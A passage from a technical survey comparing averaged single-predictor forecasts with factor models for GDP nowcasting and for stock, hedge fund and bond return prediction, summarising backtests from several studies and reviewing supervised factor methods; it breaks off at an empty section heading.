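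Weighting by recent errors also improved the single-indicator average at every date, which seems to contradict the seven-country results. The difference may be due to how far the weights moved from equal. Kuzin and colleagues used inverse-error weights based on the past four quarters, and such weights usually stay fairly close to equal. When they used the same four quarters to pick a single best indicator, the ratio was above 1 at four of the six dates and reached 1.26.

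The ratios are noisy. The averaged factor forecasts look most accurate in the last column, where the forecaster had the least information. This pattern makes no economic sense, and with 32 quarters a few lucky forecasts can produce it. Differences of 0.05 between methods in this table therefore mean little.

In hindsight, a few indicators beat every average. One of them, a survey of wholesalers' business expectations, had ratios of 0.67 to 0.87, but nobody could have identified it in advance. When Kuzin and colleagues looked only at 2004 to 2007, the indicators ranked differently. The ranking of the factor models changed less, perhaps because a factor's weights on the indicators can adjust as new data arrive.

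### The same instability in six countries

Kuzin, Marcellino and Schumacher's *Pooling versus model selection for nowcasting GDP with many predictors* (2013) extended the study to the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Germany, France and Italy, with between 60 and 190 monthly indicators per country. Its appendix shows how quickly the best US models fell in the rankings. The table gives each model's rank within its own family and, in brackets, the ratio of its MSFE to that of a forecast based on average past growth.

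| US model | 1990–1999 | 2000–2007 | 2008–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction spending | 1st (0.49) | 104th (1.06) | 72nd (0.53) |
| Industrial production without energy | 140th (0.80) | 2nd (0.77) | 1st (0.22) |
| Best factor model of the 1990s | 1st (0.53) | 67th (1.20) | 38th (0.25) |

Forecasts based on construction spending halved the MSFE in the 1990s but increased it from 2000 to 2007. The best factor model of the 1990s also failed in the later period, so using factors does not protect a forecaster who has to choose a single specification. Models with four to six factors ranked highest in the 1990s, while the two best models from 2000 to 2007 had only one.

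The ratios for 2008 and 2009 are low mainly because the benchmark forecast badly. The MSFE of average past growth was nearly six times as high as in the previous period, because an average of past growth rates does not predict a deep recession. This made it easier for models that used current data to look good. Still, in most of the six countries, nearly all the factor models beat the benchmark in those two years, while many single-indicator models did not.

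The 2013 study concluded that averaging gives nowcasts that are stable over time, unlike those from single models. In *Forecasting GDP with many predictors in a small open economy*, Chow, Fei and Han (2023) count that study as evidence for factors over averaged single-indicator forecasts. They also cite two later studies, by Heinisch and Scheufele (2018) and Kuck and Schweikert (2021), that found the opposite for Germany.

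Factor models also did best in a larger European comparison. Barhoumi, Rünstler and colleagues (2008), in *Short-term forecasting of GDP using large monthly datasets*, also allowed for publication delays. They found that models using monthly data beat purely quarterly ones, and that factor models were the best of the monthly models. The journal version, *Short-term forecasting of GDP using large datasets* (2009), covers ten countries and adds that the improvement over the simpler quarterly models was limited.

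### Crises and calm years

Chow and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, using 95 monthly indicators to forecast Singapore's GDP for the 52 quarters from late 2007 to the third quarter of 2020. Singapore depends heavily on trade, and the GDP and leading indexes of its trading partners received the largest weights in the combination.

The table compares a two-factor model with a combination of single-indicator forecasts weighted by their errors over the past four quarters. The MSFE ratios in the table are the squares of the root mean squared error ratios that Chow and colleagues report. A ratio below 1 means the factor model did better.

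| Period | Same quarter, month 3 | Month 2 | Month 1 | Quarter before, month 3 | Month 2 | Month 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007 Q4 – 2010 Q2 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Calm years, 2010 Q3 – 2019 Q4 | 0.94 | 1.25 | 1.21 | 1.04 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| Pandemic, 2020 Q1 – Q3 | 1.28 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Whole period | 1.06 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

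The combination was more accurate at five of the six dates in the calm years, and the factor model was more accurate at most dates in both crises. Leroux and colleagues found the same split between recessions and other times in the US. Chow and colleagues attribute the combination's lower accuracy in the crises to its smoothness. As its heavy shrinkage implies, the average of nearly a hundred forecasts barely moved when growth collapsed, while the factor forecasts fell with growth. Galli and co-authors (2019) found the same for Switzerland.

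Few of these differences are statistically significant. In the financial crisis only the 0.69 is, and in the calm years only the 1.21 for forecasts made in the second month of the previous quarter. The combination was usually ahead for 38 of the 52 quarters, but the whole-period row makes factors look far better at nowcasting Singapore's GDP. That row is a very poor guide because it mostly reflects the three pandemic quarters.

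## Backtests on stock and other asset returns

Stock returns are much harder to predict than current-quarter GDP, for which forecasters already have some monthly data. If a publicly available number such as the dividend yield reliably predicted a high return next month, investors would buy today, and the price would rise until most of the extra return was gone. An out-of-sample R-squared of 1% is a good result for monthly stock returns.

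In the earlier one-factor example with 360 months of data, the mean combination beat a correct factor forecast only when the true R-squared was between about 0.05% and 0.5%. The R-squared for monthly returns may well be in that range, so in theory, averaging should do better here.

The usual predictors also overlap a great deal. Huang and Lee use twelve. Five are ratios built from dividends, earnings, book value and share prices. Four describe government debt (the Treasury bill rate, the yield and the return on long-term bonds, and the term spread), two measure the extra yield or return on riskier bonds, and the last is past inflation. Several of the ratios fall when share prices rise. Two of the twelve can be calculated from the others. The term spread is the long-term yield minus the bill rate, and in logarithms the payout ratio (dividends divided by earnings) is the dividend-price ratio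 minus the earnings-price ratio. Including these two adds nothing to a full regression, but it helps the mean combination, which cannot isolate the difference between two series unless the forecaster supplies it as a separate predictor.

Finally, the relationships are unstable. The modern debate starts with Goyal and Welch (2008), who tested the usual predictors of the *equity premium*, the stock market's return minus the return on safe short-term debt. According to Huang and Lee's summary, no single predictor would have helped a real investor forecast better than the historical mean, and a regression on all of them did even worse. Goyal and Welch concluded that the equity premium had not been predictable.

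### Twelve predictors, 1927 to 2003

Huang and Lee asked whether averaging forecasts could make the same predictors useful. They used Goyal and Welch's data on the S&P 500 from 1927 to 2003 and estimated every model on a rolling window of 504 months for forecasts starting in January 1969 and 636 months for forecasts starting in January 1980. They also ran the test on annual data. The table gives MSFE ratios with the historical mean as the benchmark.

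| Method | 1 month ahead, from 1969 | 12 months ahead, from 1969 | 1 month ahead, from 1980 | 12 months ahead, from 1980 | Annual data, from 1969 | Annual data, from 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean combination | 0.982 | 0.989 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.910 | 0.983 |
| Median combination | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 1.003 | 0.939 | 1.019 |
| One factor | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.013 | 1.019 | 1.034 | 1.250 |
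| Three factors | 1.067 | 1.012 | 1.062 | 1.038 | 1.375 | 1.381 |
| Full regression | 1.010 | 1.071 | 1.059 | 1.050 | 1.901 | 1.998 |

The mean combination was the only one of these methods that never did worse than the historical mean. The one-factor forecast did about as well as the historical mean from 1969 and worse from 1980. Adding factors made the monthly forecasts worse, and using the Akaike criterion to choose the number did not help. For the one-month forecasts from 1969, this led to nearly nine factors on average and a ratio of 1.014.

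Estimating the combination weights by least squares also produced poor forecasts. With monthly data from 1969, its three versions had ratios between 1.06 and 1.10 one month ahead. With annual data, their MSFE was four to five times the historical mean's, because a 42-year window is far too short to estimate 12 weights. Shrinking the weights heavily towards equality lowered the one-month ratio to 0.976, slightly better than the mean combination. But that was the best result from nine degrees of shrinkage, and a forecaster in 1969 would not have known which to choose.

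The combination's gain is 1.8% in the test that starts in 1969 and 0.6% in the test that starts in 1980. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different windows. If the historical mean's errors were about equally large throughout, the two figures imply a gain of about 4.4% from 1969 to 1979. Those 11 years are less than a third of the longer test but would account for about three-quarters of its total gain.

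The full regression's losses show how unstable the relationships are. By the earlier formula, estimating 12 slopes from 636 months should raise the MSFE by about 2%, even if every predictor is useless. The actual MSFE ratio from 1980 was 1.059, an increase of 5.9%. Some of the excess may be bad luck, but slopes that fitted the decades before 1980 probably gave poor forecasts afterwards, especially in the 1990s, when share prices rose far above their usual level relative to dividends.

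### How much noise there is

Gains of 1% are hard to measure. Suppose a forecast truly explains 1% of the variance of monthly returns, $\sigma^2$. Its squared error is then smaller than the historical mean's by 1% of $\sigma^2$ on average. But the monthly difference has a standard deviation of about 20% of $\sigma^2$, because it depends on whether the forecast happened to be on the same side of the mean as a large, unforecastable return. After 420 months, the average difference has a standard error of about 1% of $\sigma^2$, as large as the gain.

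A forecaster would need about 1,600 months, or 133 years, of data for a true gain of 1% to be two standard errors from zero. The Clark-West test needs only about a quarter as many months, but it does not test accuracy. The standard error is smaller when forecasts vary less, and is about half a percentage point if the mean combination's forecasts vary half as much as in this example. The 1.8% gain from 1969 would then be hard to attribute to luck, but the 0.6% gain from 1980 could plausibly be luck.

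The one-factor forecast was 1.8% worse than the combination in the test starting in 1969 and 1.9% worse in the test starting in 1980. The combination's lead over the one-factor forecast is more consistent than its lead over the historical mean, although the two tests share 288 months.

### What a small gain is worth

The standard case for averaging return forecasts comes from *Out-of-Sample Equity Premium Prediction* (Rapach, Strauss and Zhou, 2010). They argue that single-predictor regressions fail because forecasters don't know the right model and because the relationships between predictors and returns keep changing. Their combinations beat the historical mean by margins that were statistically significant, valuable to an investor and consistent over time. That consistency is hard to reconcile with the shrinking gain in Huang and Lee's monthly results.

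Rapach and colleagues explain their gains in two ways. Averaging draws on many variables and makes the forecast much less volatile, and the combined forecasts are linked to the real economy. Returns may be predictable because investors demand a larger reward for holding shares in bad times, so a forecast that moves with the business cycle is more believable than one that merely fits past returns. A factor extracted from macroeconomic data would also track the cycle, so this link doesn't favor averaging over factor extraction.

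The value to an investor can be surprisingly large. Researchers usually assume a *mean-variance investor*, who likes a high average return and dislikes variance, with a risk-aversion coefficient $\gamma$ that sets the trade-off. This investor puts a share $\mu_t/(\gamma\sigma_u^2)$ of the portfolio in stocks, where $\mu_t$ is the forecast of the equity premium and $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of the part of the return that nobody can forecast. Compared with always using the long-run average premium, good forecasts then raise the investor's average utility by about

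$$\frac{R^2}{2\gamma(1-R^2)}$$

per month. With $\gamma = 5$ and a monthly R-squared of 1%, this comes to 0.1% a month, or about 1.2% a year. That is the annual fee the investor would be willing to pay for the forecasts. With $\gamma = 3$ it is about 2%.

A tiny R-squared isn't a reason to dismiss a forecast, but the forecast's value is as uncertain as the R-squared. If an estimated R-squared gain of 1% has a standard error of one percentage point, the fee an investor would pay for the forecast could easily be zero or double the estimate.

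### Factors and technical indicators

The evidence for factors in this field begins with Ludvigson and Ng (2007), who extracted common factors from hundreds of economic and financial series and used them to predict the equity premium. *Forecasting the Equity Risk Premium* (Neely, Rapach and colleagues, 2012) then added technical indicators, which academic studies had mostly ignored. These are trading rules based on past prices and volumes. One of them gives a buy signal when the average share price over the last two months is at least as high as the average over the last twelve.

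"Forecasting the Equity Risk Premium: The Role of Technical Indicators" uses 14 trading rules: six that compare moving averages of prices, two that compare the current price with the price nine or twelve months ago, and six that combine price changes with trading volume. Each rule gives a one or a zero, which can be used in a single-predictor regression. The paper also extracts a few principal components from the rules and the macroeconomic predictors together and regresses the equity premium on them.

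From 1966 to 2008, the forecasts had an out-of-sample R-squared of 1.66% relative to the historical mean, and an investor with risk aversion $\gamma = 5$ would have paid 5.32% a year for them. The best earlier method the researchers knew of, Ferreira and Santa-Clara's "sum-of-the-parts" approach, had an R-squared of 1.18% and was worth 2.97% a year.

These results are strong, but the comparison changes both the predictors and the method, so it does not isolate the benefit of using factors. Most of the gain may come from the technical rules. Neely and colleagues found that these rules tend to detect the fall in the equity premium around the start of a recession, while macroeconomic variables detect its rise near the recession's end. Factors may suit this set of predictors particularly well, because fourteen versions of the same trend signal are nearly duplicates. The earlier example with copies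 showed that a one-factor forecast improves a lot when the duplicated predictor is the useful one.

The investor gains are also larger than the forecasts' average accuracy can explain. The formula above implies gains of about 2% a year for an R-squared of 1.66% and about 1.4% for one of 1.18%, but the reported gains are two to three times as large. The formula assumes constant variance and no limits on the portfolio, whereas Neely and colleagues estimated the variance from the past five years and kept the share in stocks between 0% and 150%. But the main reason is probably that the forecasts led the investor to hold fewer shares in a few very bad months.

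Their results for a single rule support this. The rule comparing two-month and twelve-month moving averages was worth 3.58% a year over the whole period and 19.51% a year in recessions. Recessions accounted for about 15% of the months but roughly four-fifths of the gain. Outside recessions, the rule was worth less than 1% a year. There were only seven recessions in those 43 years, and a forecaster can't know whether the next one will resemble them.

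### More predictors, and another country

In *Does a lot help a lot?*, Baetje (2018) compared averages of single-predictor forecasts with factor extraction, the kind of comparison that the technical-indicator study lacks. He used 124 US macroeconomic and financial series to forecast the market's excess return and the extra returns on small companies, cheap companies and recent winners (the size, value and momentum premiums), at horizons from one month to two years. The factor methods included a supervised version that accounts for how each predictor relates to returns.

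His forecasts start in February 1975, just after the recession in which Goyal and Welch found that the usual predictors worked best, so the test leaves out the most favourable years. The factor methods fitted the data very well in sample, but their out-of-sample errors were highly volatile. Averaging did better, and did so consistently for the market return and the size premium. He does not report the same success for the value and momentum premiums.

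This is the clearest evidence that averaging forecasts works better than extracting factors for predicting returns, because both methods had access to the same large data set. It also fits the algebra, since heavy shrinkage helps when the true slopes are close to zero. Baetje also notes that a 2013 review reported good results for principal components of the standard predictors, but that the same predictors did considerably worse than the historical mean in a more recent sample.

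Hindsight still affects these backtests when the favourable years are left out. The dividend yield, the term spread and the other standard predictors became standard because earlier researchers found that they predicted US returns. A backtest on the same returns therefore starts with predictors already known to have worked, and averaging their forecasts doesn't remove that advantage.

Champagne, Chrétien and Coggins, in *Equity Premium Predictability*, tried to get around this with Canadian data, which few researchers had used. They started with 36 monthly variables, chose 25 of them using data from 1950 to 1969, and tested forecasts on data from 1970 to 2015. They compared 27 versions of two approaches, averaging single-predictor forecasts and running one regression on several predictors, but did not test common factors.

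In Canada, averaging forecasts worked with many predictors but lost its forecasting ability with only a few. As the earlier arithmetic implies, averaging only a few forecasts leaves too much noise. But more forecasts are not always better, since both approaches were most accurate with the nine variables that had the best record before 1970.

The unrestricted regressions overfitted, as they had in the US. Champagne and colleagues found that simple economic limits on the forecasts corrected most of the problem, especially a ceiling on the forecast premium. With these limits, the regressions did about as well as averaging. The best versions of each had an R-squared between 1% and 2% and were worth more than 3% a year to an investor with $\gamma = 3$. The formula gives 2% to 4%, so the two measures agree here, unlike in the technical-indicator study.

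So heavy shrinkage helps in this setting, but averaging is only one way to get it. A forecaster who distrusts extreme forecasts may do equally well.

The Canadian data also revealed one case of hindsight in the choice of predictors. The most common set in US studies (the dividend-price ratio, the relative bill yield, the term premium and the credit premium) had no out-of-sample forecasting power in Canada when put into one regression. However, the test isn't fully independent of the US record, because the Canadian market fell in 1973–74, 1987 and 2008, as the American one did, and the candidate variables came largely from the existing literature.

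### Hedge funds and bonds

Hedge funds are a different test because their returns depend on trading strategies as well as on the market. Panopoulou and Vrontos (2015), in *Hedge fund return predictability; To combine forecasts or combine information?*, forecast 15 hedge fund return indices, each covering one type of strategy. They used 32 predictors and monthly data from 1994 to 2013, and tested the forecasts on the last 120 months. Most hedge fund returns depend on the previous month's return, so they used an autoregression with one lag as the benchmark instead of the historical mean.

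| Method | Indices (of 15) for which it beat the autoregression |
|---|---|
| Mean combination | 13 |
| Ridge regression, lasso and an average of mixtures of the two | 9 |
| Regression on significant predictors only, with bagging | 5 |
| Regression on significant predictors only | 3 |
| Principal components of the single-predictor forecasts | 3 |
| Full regression | 2 |

The full regression was unlikely to forecast well because it estimates 33 slopes, counting the one on last month's return, from 120 months of data at the start of the test. By the earlier formula, estimating that many slopes raises the MSFE by 38% at first and still by 16% at the end. Ridge regression and the lasso, which avoid most of this increase, came second.

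Thirteen out of fifteen is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it counts even a tiny gain as a win and the indices are not independent. Two of them have a correlation of 0.92, and all of them cover the same 120 months, including the 2008 crisis. The mean combination also did not have the largest gains. Averaging only the 20% of forecasts with the best recent records gave the lowest ratios, and for funds that try to be neutral to the stock market, principal components of the forecasts had a ratio of 0.84.

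The ranking also changed in the crisis. When Panopoulou and Vrontos repeated the exercise for 2007 to 2009, the methods that put all the predictors into one model improved. The same happened in the US and Singapore output data.

Averaging also works for individual hedge funds. *Hedge Fund Return Predictability Under the Magnifying Glass* (2013) combines forecasts of each fund's return from separate predictors, and a strategy based on the combined forecasts outperformed its competitors out of sample. Funds whose returns were predictable in sample also tended to be predictable out of sample. This is encouraging because in-sample and out-of-sample predictability are often only weakly related in the equity premium literature.

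For bonds, the main evidence favours factors. Ludvigson and Ng (2009) extracted principal components from a very large number of macroeconomic series and used them to predict bond returns. A link to the business cycle makes sense because growth and inflation move interest rates, which move bond prices. If one or two pervasive factors drive the target, the factor forecast should in theory be more accurate once the R-squared exceeds about half a percent. But the success of the factors doesn't establish that an average of single-predictor forecasts would have done worse.

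### Recent decades

The case for averaging equity premium forecasts has weakened since 2010. In *Predicting the Equity Premium with Combination Forecasts*, Denk and Löffler (2024) tested combinations, penalized regressions and methods that compress the predictors, and found no evidence that any of them had predictive ability in recent decades. Switching from averaging to factors would therefore not have helped.

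They trace much of the combination's decline to a higher correlation among the single-predictor forecasts' errors. The arithmetic from the seven-country study shows how this can matter. Suppose each of 13 forecasts differs from the historical mean by an amount whose average square is 1% of the return variance, and each is slightly useful but has an MSFE ratio of 1.002 on its own. If the forecasts' departures from the historical mean have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the average forecast has a ratio of about 0.995. If the correlation rises to 0.8, the ratio goes back to 1.000. Each predictor is as useful as before, but averaging removes less of the forecasts' error because they tend to make the same mistakes at the same time.

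This weakens one of the main reasons to expect averaging to work well on returns. Similar predictors reduce the damage from the combination's shrinkage, but only if their forecasts are right on average. If a group of valuation ratios all predict the wrong direction for a decade, averaging them does not remove the error.

Goyal, Welch and Zafirov examined the usual predictors further in a sequel to the 2008 study, circulated in 2021. A 2026 study of combination weights takes its predictors from their updated data set.

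### A diagnostic for equal weights

In *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask when a forecaster should use equal weights and when estimated ones. Their "Golden Criterion" is that equal weights are optimal if a column of ones is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, the matrix of the forecasts' average squared errors and error products. Elliott published the same condition in 2011, though Feng, Huang and colleagues write that the literature had missed it. Elliott's version is that every row of $\Sigma$ has the same sum, which is equivalent because multiplying $\Sigma$ by a column of ones gives the row sums.

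Their method for choosing the weights has three steps.

1. Estimate the optimal weights $\hat w$ from an early stretch of past errors.
2. On a later stretch, find the $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for which the weights $\lambda/N + (1-\lambda)\hat w_i$ would have given the smallest MSFE. At $\lambda = 1$ these are equal weights. The answer has a simple formula, because the MSFE is quadratic in $\lambda$.
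3. Use the resulting weights for the forecasts that follow.

Weights that only fit noise in the first stretch will do badly in the second, and $\lambda$ will then be close to one.

Feng and colleagues forecast the S&P 500's excess return with 13 predictors, using data that start in 1996 and a test period from January 2007 to August 2019. One month ahead, combinations with equal or estimated weights did worse than the historical mean, as did regressions on the first principal component or the first three. Combinations with adaptive weights did better than the historical mean in every version of the test, with an R-squared of up to 5.41%. At three and six months, no method dominated. At 12 and 24 months, estimated weights were among the best.

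The one-month result warrants caution. Its R-squared of 5% is about three times the figure for principal components with technical indicators, and it is the highest from several ways of splitting the sample. The split reported as best estimates the first set of weights from six months of errors. With 13 forecasts, infinitely many sets of weights fit six months perfectly, so the starting weights are partly arbitrary. In that version, $\lambda$ was above 0.9 in two-thirds of the months. The weights were then nearly equal, and equal weights alone forecast less accurately than the historical mean. So most of the gain must come from the remaining third of the months or from small weights on extreme forecasts.

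The long-horizon results are even stronger, but even less certain. Forecasts combined using weights based on discounted past errors had an R-squared of 33% for 12-month returns and 57% for 24-month returns. But the test period contains only about six separate two-year periods, and it starts just before the financial crisis. A forecaster predicting two-year returns also learns each error two years late, so it is hard to see how weights that emphasise recent errors could have done so well.

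To check whether real data come close to the condition, Feng and colleagues compare the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ with its average row sum, and treat a close match as a sign that equal weights suit the data. This check is less informative for stock returns, where the match will nearly always be close because most of every forecast's error is the same unforecastable part of the return.

Suppose two forecasts have mean squared forecast errors (MSFEs) of 1.00 and 1.02, and the average product of their errors is 1.005. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these values is 2.01505, almost the same as the average row sum of 2.015. Yet the optimal weights are 1.5 and −0.5, which give an MSFE of 0.9975, against 1.0075 for equal weights. The diagnostic correctly indicates that equal weights are within about 1% of the optimum, which would be good enough for forecasting GDP or inflation. For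 monthly stock returns, however, 1% is about as much as anyone hopes to gain over the historical mean.

A forecaster may not be able to estimate those better weights, and the second stretch of data in the adaptive method is a sensible way to check. When Feng and colleagues extended the data to December 2024, the adaptive weights still gave the most accurate forecasts one month ahead, but forecasts were noticeably less accurate overall than in the test that ended in 2019.

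## Methods that mix combination and factors

The mean combination and the factor forecast differ in several ways, so a backtest of one against the other does not show which difference mattered. Researchers have proposed many methods that share some features with each, and comparing these with the two original methods helps to separate the effects of those differences.

| Method | Does the target affect the weights on predictors? | Size of the response | What survives |
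|---|---|---|---|
| Mean combination | Yes | Fixed at $1/N$ | A little of every component |
| Factor forecast | No | Estimated | The first few components |
| Components of the forecasts, scaled components | Yes | Estimated | The first few components of the reweighted data |
| Targeted predictors | Yes, by keeping or dropping each one | Estimated | The first few components of the series kept |
| Three-pass regression filter | Yes | Estimated | One or a few supervised indexes |
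| Complete subset regressions | Yes | Set by the subset size | Part of every component |
| Iterated combination | Yes | Estimated | The same index as the mean combination |

### Principal components of the forecasts

A forecaster can extract components from the single-predictor forecasts instead of from the predictors. Huang and Lee's version has four steps.

1. Record the $N$ single-predictor forecasts over a run of past dates.
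2. Extract the first few principal components of these $N$ series.
3. Regress the target on the components and a constant over the same dates.
4. Apply the estimated coefficients to the latest forecasts.

The result is still a weighted average of the forecasts plus a constant. The weights are $\hat\Lambda\hat\alpha$, where $\hat\Lambda$ holds the loadings and $\hat\alpha$ the coefficients from the third step. Lee points out that these weights account for the correlations among the forecasts, even though the forecaster estimates only a few coefficients. The mean combination is the case with one component, equal loadings, a constant of zero and a slope of one.

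Chan, Stock and Watson (1999), in *A dynamic factor model framework for forecast combination*, give a reason to expect one component to be enough. They write each forecast as

$$\hat y^{(i)}_{t+1} = \lambda_i\mu_t + e_{it},$$

where $\mu_t$ is the best possible forecast and $e_{it}$ is the forecast's own error. The factor that all the forecasts share is then the very thing the forecaster wants.

They tested this in simulations with 100 periods, in which $\mu_t$ and the unforecastable part of the target both had variance 1. With 30 forecasts that all responded fully to $\mu_t$ ($\lambda_i = 1$), the simple average had an MSFE 3.2% above the minimum, compared with 4.2% for the first component and 48% for least-squares weights. When the mean of $\lambda_i$ was 0.6, the simple average had an MSFE 19.2% above the minimum, compared with 9.4% for the first component.

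The average's loss in the second case comes almost entirely from its weak response to $\mu_t$. It captures only 0.6 of $\mu_t$, and the missing 0.4 adds $0.4^2 = 0.16$ to the MSFE. The forecasts' own errors add the remaining $1/30$ or so. The component does better because its regression can scale the average back up.

The results on real data were very different. Chan and colleagues used 215 monthly US series, most of them covering 1959 to 1996, and forecast each from its own past in 49 ways, including autoregressions, exponential smoothing and neural networks. These forecasts come from rival models of one series rather than from single predictors, but the combining problem is the same. The table gives MSFE ratios against a four-lag autoregression, averaged over the series. The combinations start in 1972 in most cases.

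| Method | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.946 | 0.874 | 0.775 |
| First component | 0.975 | 0.978 | 1.014 |
| First two components | 0.977 | 1.007 | 1.048 |
| Nearly unrestricted regression weights | 1.805 | 2.025 | 1.865 |

These figures depend on a rule that cut back any forecast of a change larger than the series had recorded. Without the rule, a few extreme forecasts from the nonlinear models made both the simple average and the component very inaccurate. A mean that dropped the highest 20% and lowest 20% of forecasts still had a ratio of 0.953 one month ahead.

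Chan and colleagues could not fully explain why the component did so much worse than in the simulations. They suggest that the quality of each forecast may change over time, but the component did well in simulations that included such changes. They also suggest that the forecasts' own errors may be strongly correlated.

A simpler explanation may be error in the regression that turns the component into a forecast. All 49 forecasts are of the level of the same series, so they are usually close together, and their first component is nearly the simple average. The regression then estimates a constant and a slope, which the simple average fixes at zero and one. For a series with a trend, the latest value is far from the past average, so a small error in the slope changes the forecast a lot. The earliest regressions were estimated on only about two years of forecasts, with fewer known outcomes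 at longer horizons. This fits the table, where the component's MSFE is 3% above the simple average's at one month, 12% at six months and 31% at twelve.

Huang and Lee applied the method to the twelve equity premium predictors. For one-month forecasts from 1969, one component of the forecasts had an MSFE ratio of 0.986 against the historical mean, compared with 1.000 for one factor of the predictors. Across their ten tests on monthly and annual data, the component of the forecasts beat the factor of the predictors nine times but beat the mean combination only once.

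So using the target to form the component helped, but estimating the loadings and the slope did not. Adding more components was risky. Selecting the number of components with the Akaike criterion gave about nine on average for the one-month forecasts from 1969, and the ratio rose to 1.043. With annual data, the ratio was 4.6.

Lee, however, reports that weights of this kind did better than equal weights in work by Hillebrand and co-authors and in a 2009 paper by Tu and Lee. Huang and Lee attribute the component's losses partly to having only twelve predictors, too few to estimate the loadings well.

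### Dropping predictors before extracting factors

A simpler way to supervise a factor forecast is to leave out the predictors that look useless. Bai and Ng called the remaining ones *targeted predictors* in 2008. Their basic procedure is:

1. Regress the target on each predictor separately, together with the target's own past.
2. Keep the predictors whose t-statistic is larger than a threshold, such as 1.65 in absolute value.
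3. Extract principal components from the predictors that remain.
4. Regress the target on those components.

In the second step, they also tried the lasso and related methods, which select predictors jointly and so avoid keeping several near-copies of the same series. Bair and co-authors had already screened predictors by their correlation with the outcome in 2006, according to *Sufficient Forecasting Using Factor Models*.

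Bai and Ng found that factors from fewer, more informative predictors forecast US inflation better at every horizon than factors from the full data set. The selected predictors changed with the horizon and the sample period, so a forecaster has to repeat the selection at each date. A backtest that selects them once from the whole sample would use information from the future.

The screen removes most useless predictors, but a threshold of 1.65 still lets through about 10% of them. If 30 of 131 predictors are useful and all 30 pass, about 10 of the 101 useless ones also pass, so the share of useless predictors falls from 77% to about 25%. If none of the 131 is useful, about 13 still pass, and the forecaster extracts factors from noise.

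### Scaling predictors by their own slopes

A threshold can drop a predictor with a t-statistic of 1.6 and keep one with 1.7. *Scaled principal components* avoid this by giving each predictor a weight that depends smoothly on how well it forecasts. Huang, Jiang and colleagues proposed the method in *Scaled PCA* (2019; journal version 2022).

1. Regress the target on each standardised predictor to get its own slope $\hat\beta_i$.
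2. Replace each predictor with $\hat\beta_i x_{it}$.
3. Extract principal components from the scaled predictors, without standardising them again.
4. Regress the target on the components.

The scaled predictor $\hat\beta_i x_{it}$ is the single-predictor forecast minus the target's average. Scaled components are therefore almost the same as components of the forecasts. The main difference is that Huang and Lee's method uses forecasts recorded at past dates, whose slopes change as data arrive, while the scaled method uses one set of slopes for all dates.

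The table shows the results of applying the method to the two-predictor examples from earlier, again with unlimited data. It gives the share of the predictable variance that each method loses. The third row adds eight irrelevant series with correlations of 0.5 with one another. The last row is the example of a gap between two interest rates.

| Example | Mean combination | One factor | First partial-least-squares component | One scaled component |
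|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only $x_1$ matters | 24% | 40% | 3% | 0% |
| Both matter equally | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both matter, plus eight irrelevant series | 77% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gap between two similar series | 90% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Scaling removes the irrelevant series because their own slopes are zero, but the method fails completely in the last row. The two interest rates have own slopes of 0.05 and −0.05, so they move in opposite directions after scaling. The component with the most variance is then the difference between the scaled series, which is proportional to the sum of the two rates and does not predict the target. Partial least squares adds the scaled series instead, which gives a multiple of the gap. The scaling method uses the target only to scale the predictors and then picks components by their variance, so a forecaster who expects gaps to matter needs more than one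 component.

With limited data, the benefit depends on how predictable the target is, because a useless predictor's estimated slope is rarely exactly zero. With 360 months of data, a predictor that has a correlation of 0.3 with the target ends up, on average, with about 33 times the variance of a useless one. If the correlation is 0.07, as it might be for monthly stock returns, the ratio is less than three, which is a small advantage when the data include a hundred useless predictors. That may be one reason why averaging beat Baetje's factor methods, including the supervised one, at forecasting the stock market's return.

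When Huang and colleagues used macroeconomic data to predict bond returns in their 2019 tests, targeted predictors and partial least squares gave similar results to scaled components. All three methods use the target to determine how much each predictor counts, and exactly how they do so seems to have mattered little there.

### Adding lags, and more steps

In *Supervised Dynamic PCA* (2023), Gao and Tsay regress the target separately on each predictor and several of that predictor's past values, using an information criterion to choose the number of lags. They extract components from the fitted values and can then use the lasso to choose among the components. The fitted values are single-predictor forecasts, so this is again a version of the method Chan and colleagues tried in 1999.

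Chan and colleagues used forecasts of observations that the models had not seen, whereas this method uses fitted values, which come from the same data as the slopes. This avoids the need for a hold-out period, but even a useless predictor's fitted values will be correlated with the target in the estimation sample, so the last regression tends to respond too strongly.

According to *Time Series Forecasting with Many Predictors* (2024), Gao and Tsay's method had a lower MSFE than both ordinary factors and scaled components. A plausible reason is that their method allows for lags, since a predictor such as building permits may take several months to affect the target.

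Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly adds further steps:

- *A Supervised Screening and Regularized Factor-Based Method for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) drops predictors with a low correlation with the target, scales the rest by their own slopes, extracts components and then applies the lasso. The comparison is with ordinary and scaled components on Chinese macroeconomic data.
- *Forecasting High Dimensional Time Series with Dynamic Dimension Reduction* (2025) lets the number of lags differ between the step that builds the components and the step that forecasts from them, and lets the weights on the predictors depend on the horizon.
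- Hounyo and Li (2026), in *Forecasting economic time series in the presence of weak factors*, scale the predictors by their slopes and then use the target again in further steps. They designed the method for factors too weak for ordinary principal components to find.
- *Supervised Mixed-Frequency Learning for Macro-Financial Forecasting When Factors are Weak* (2026) carries this approach over to the MIDAS regressions used in nowcasting.
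- *Supervised Factor-Augmented Matrix Regression with Weak Factors* (2026) applies screening to data with two dimensions, such as employment by US state and industry.

Each step adds a setting to tune, such as the screening threshold, the number of components, the number of lags or the lasso penalty. Five values for each of these four settings give 625 versions to try on the same history. The comparisons with ordinary and scaled components show whether the new step improves on the method it extends. A forecaster choosing between families of methods also needs a comparison with a plain average of the single-predictor forecasts.

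More supervision has not always improved forecasts. In Stock and Watson's 2012 study, shrinkage methods guided by the target were slightly less accurate than five ordinary factors for the typical series.

### The three-pass regression filter

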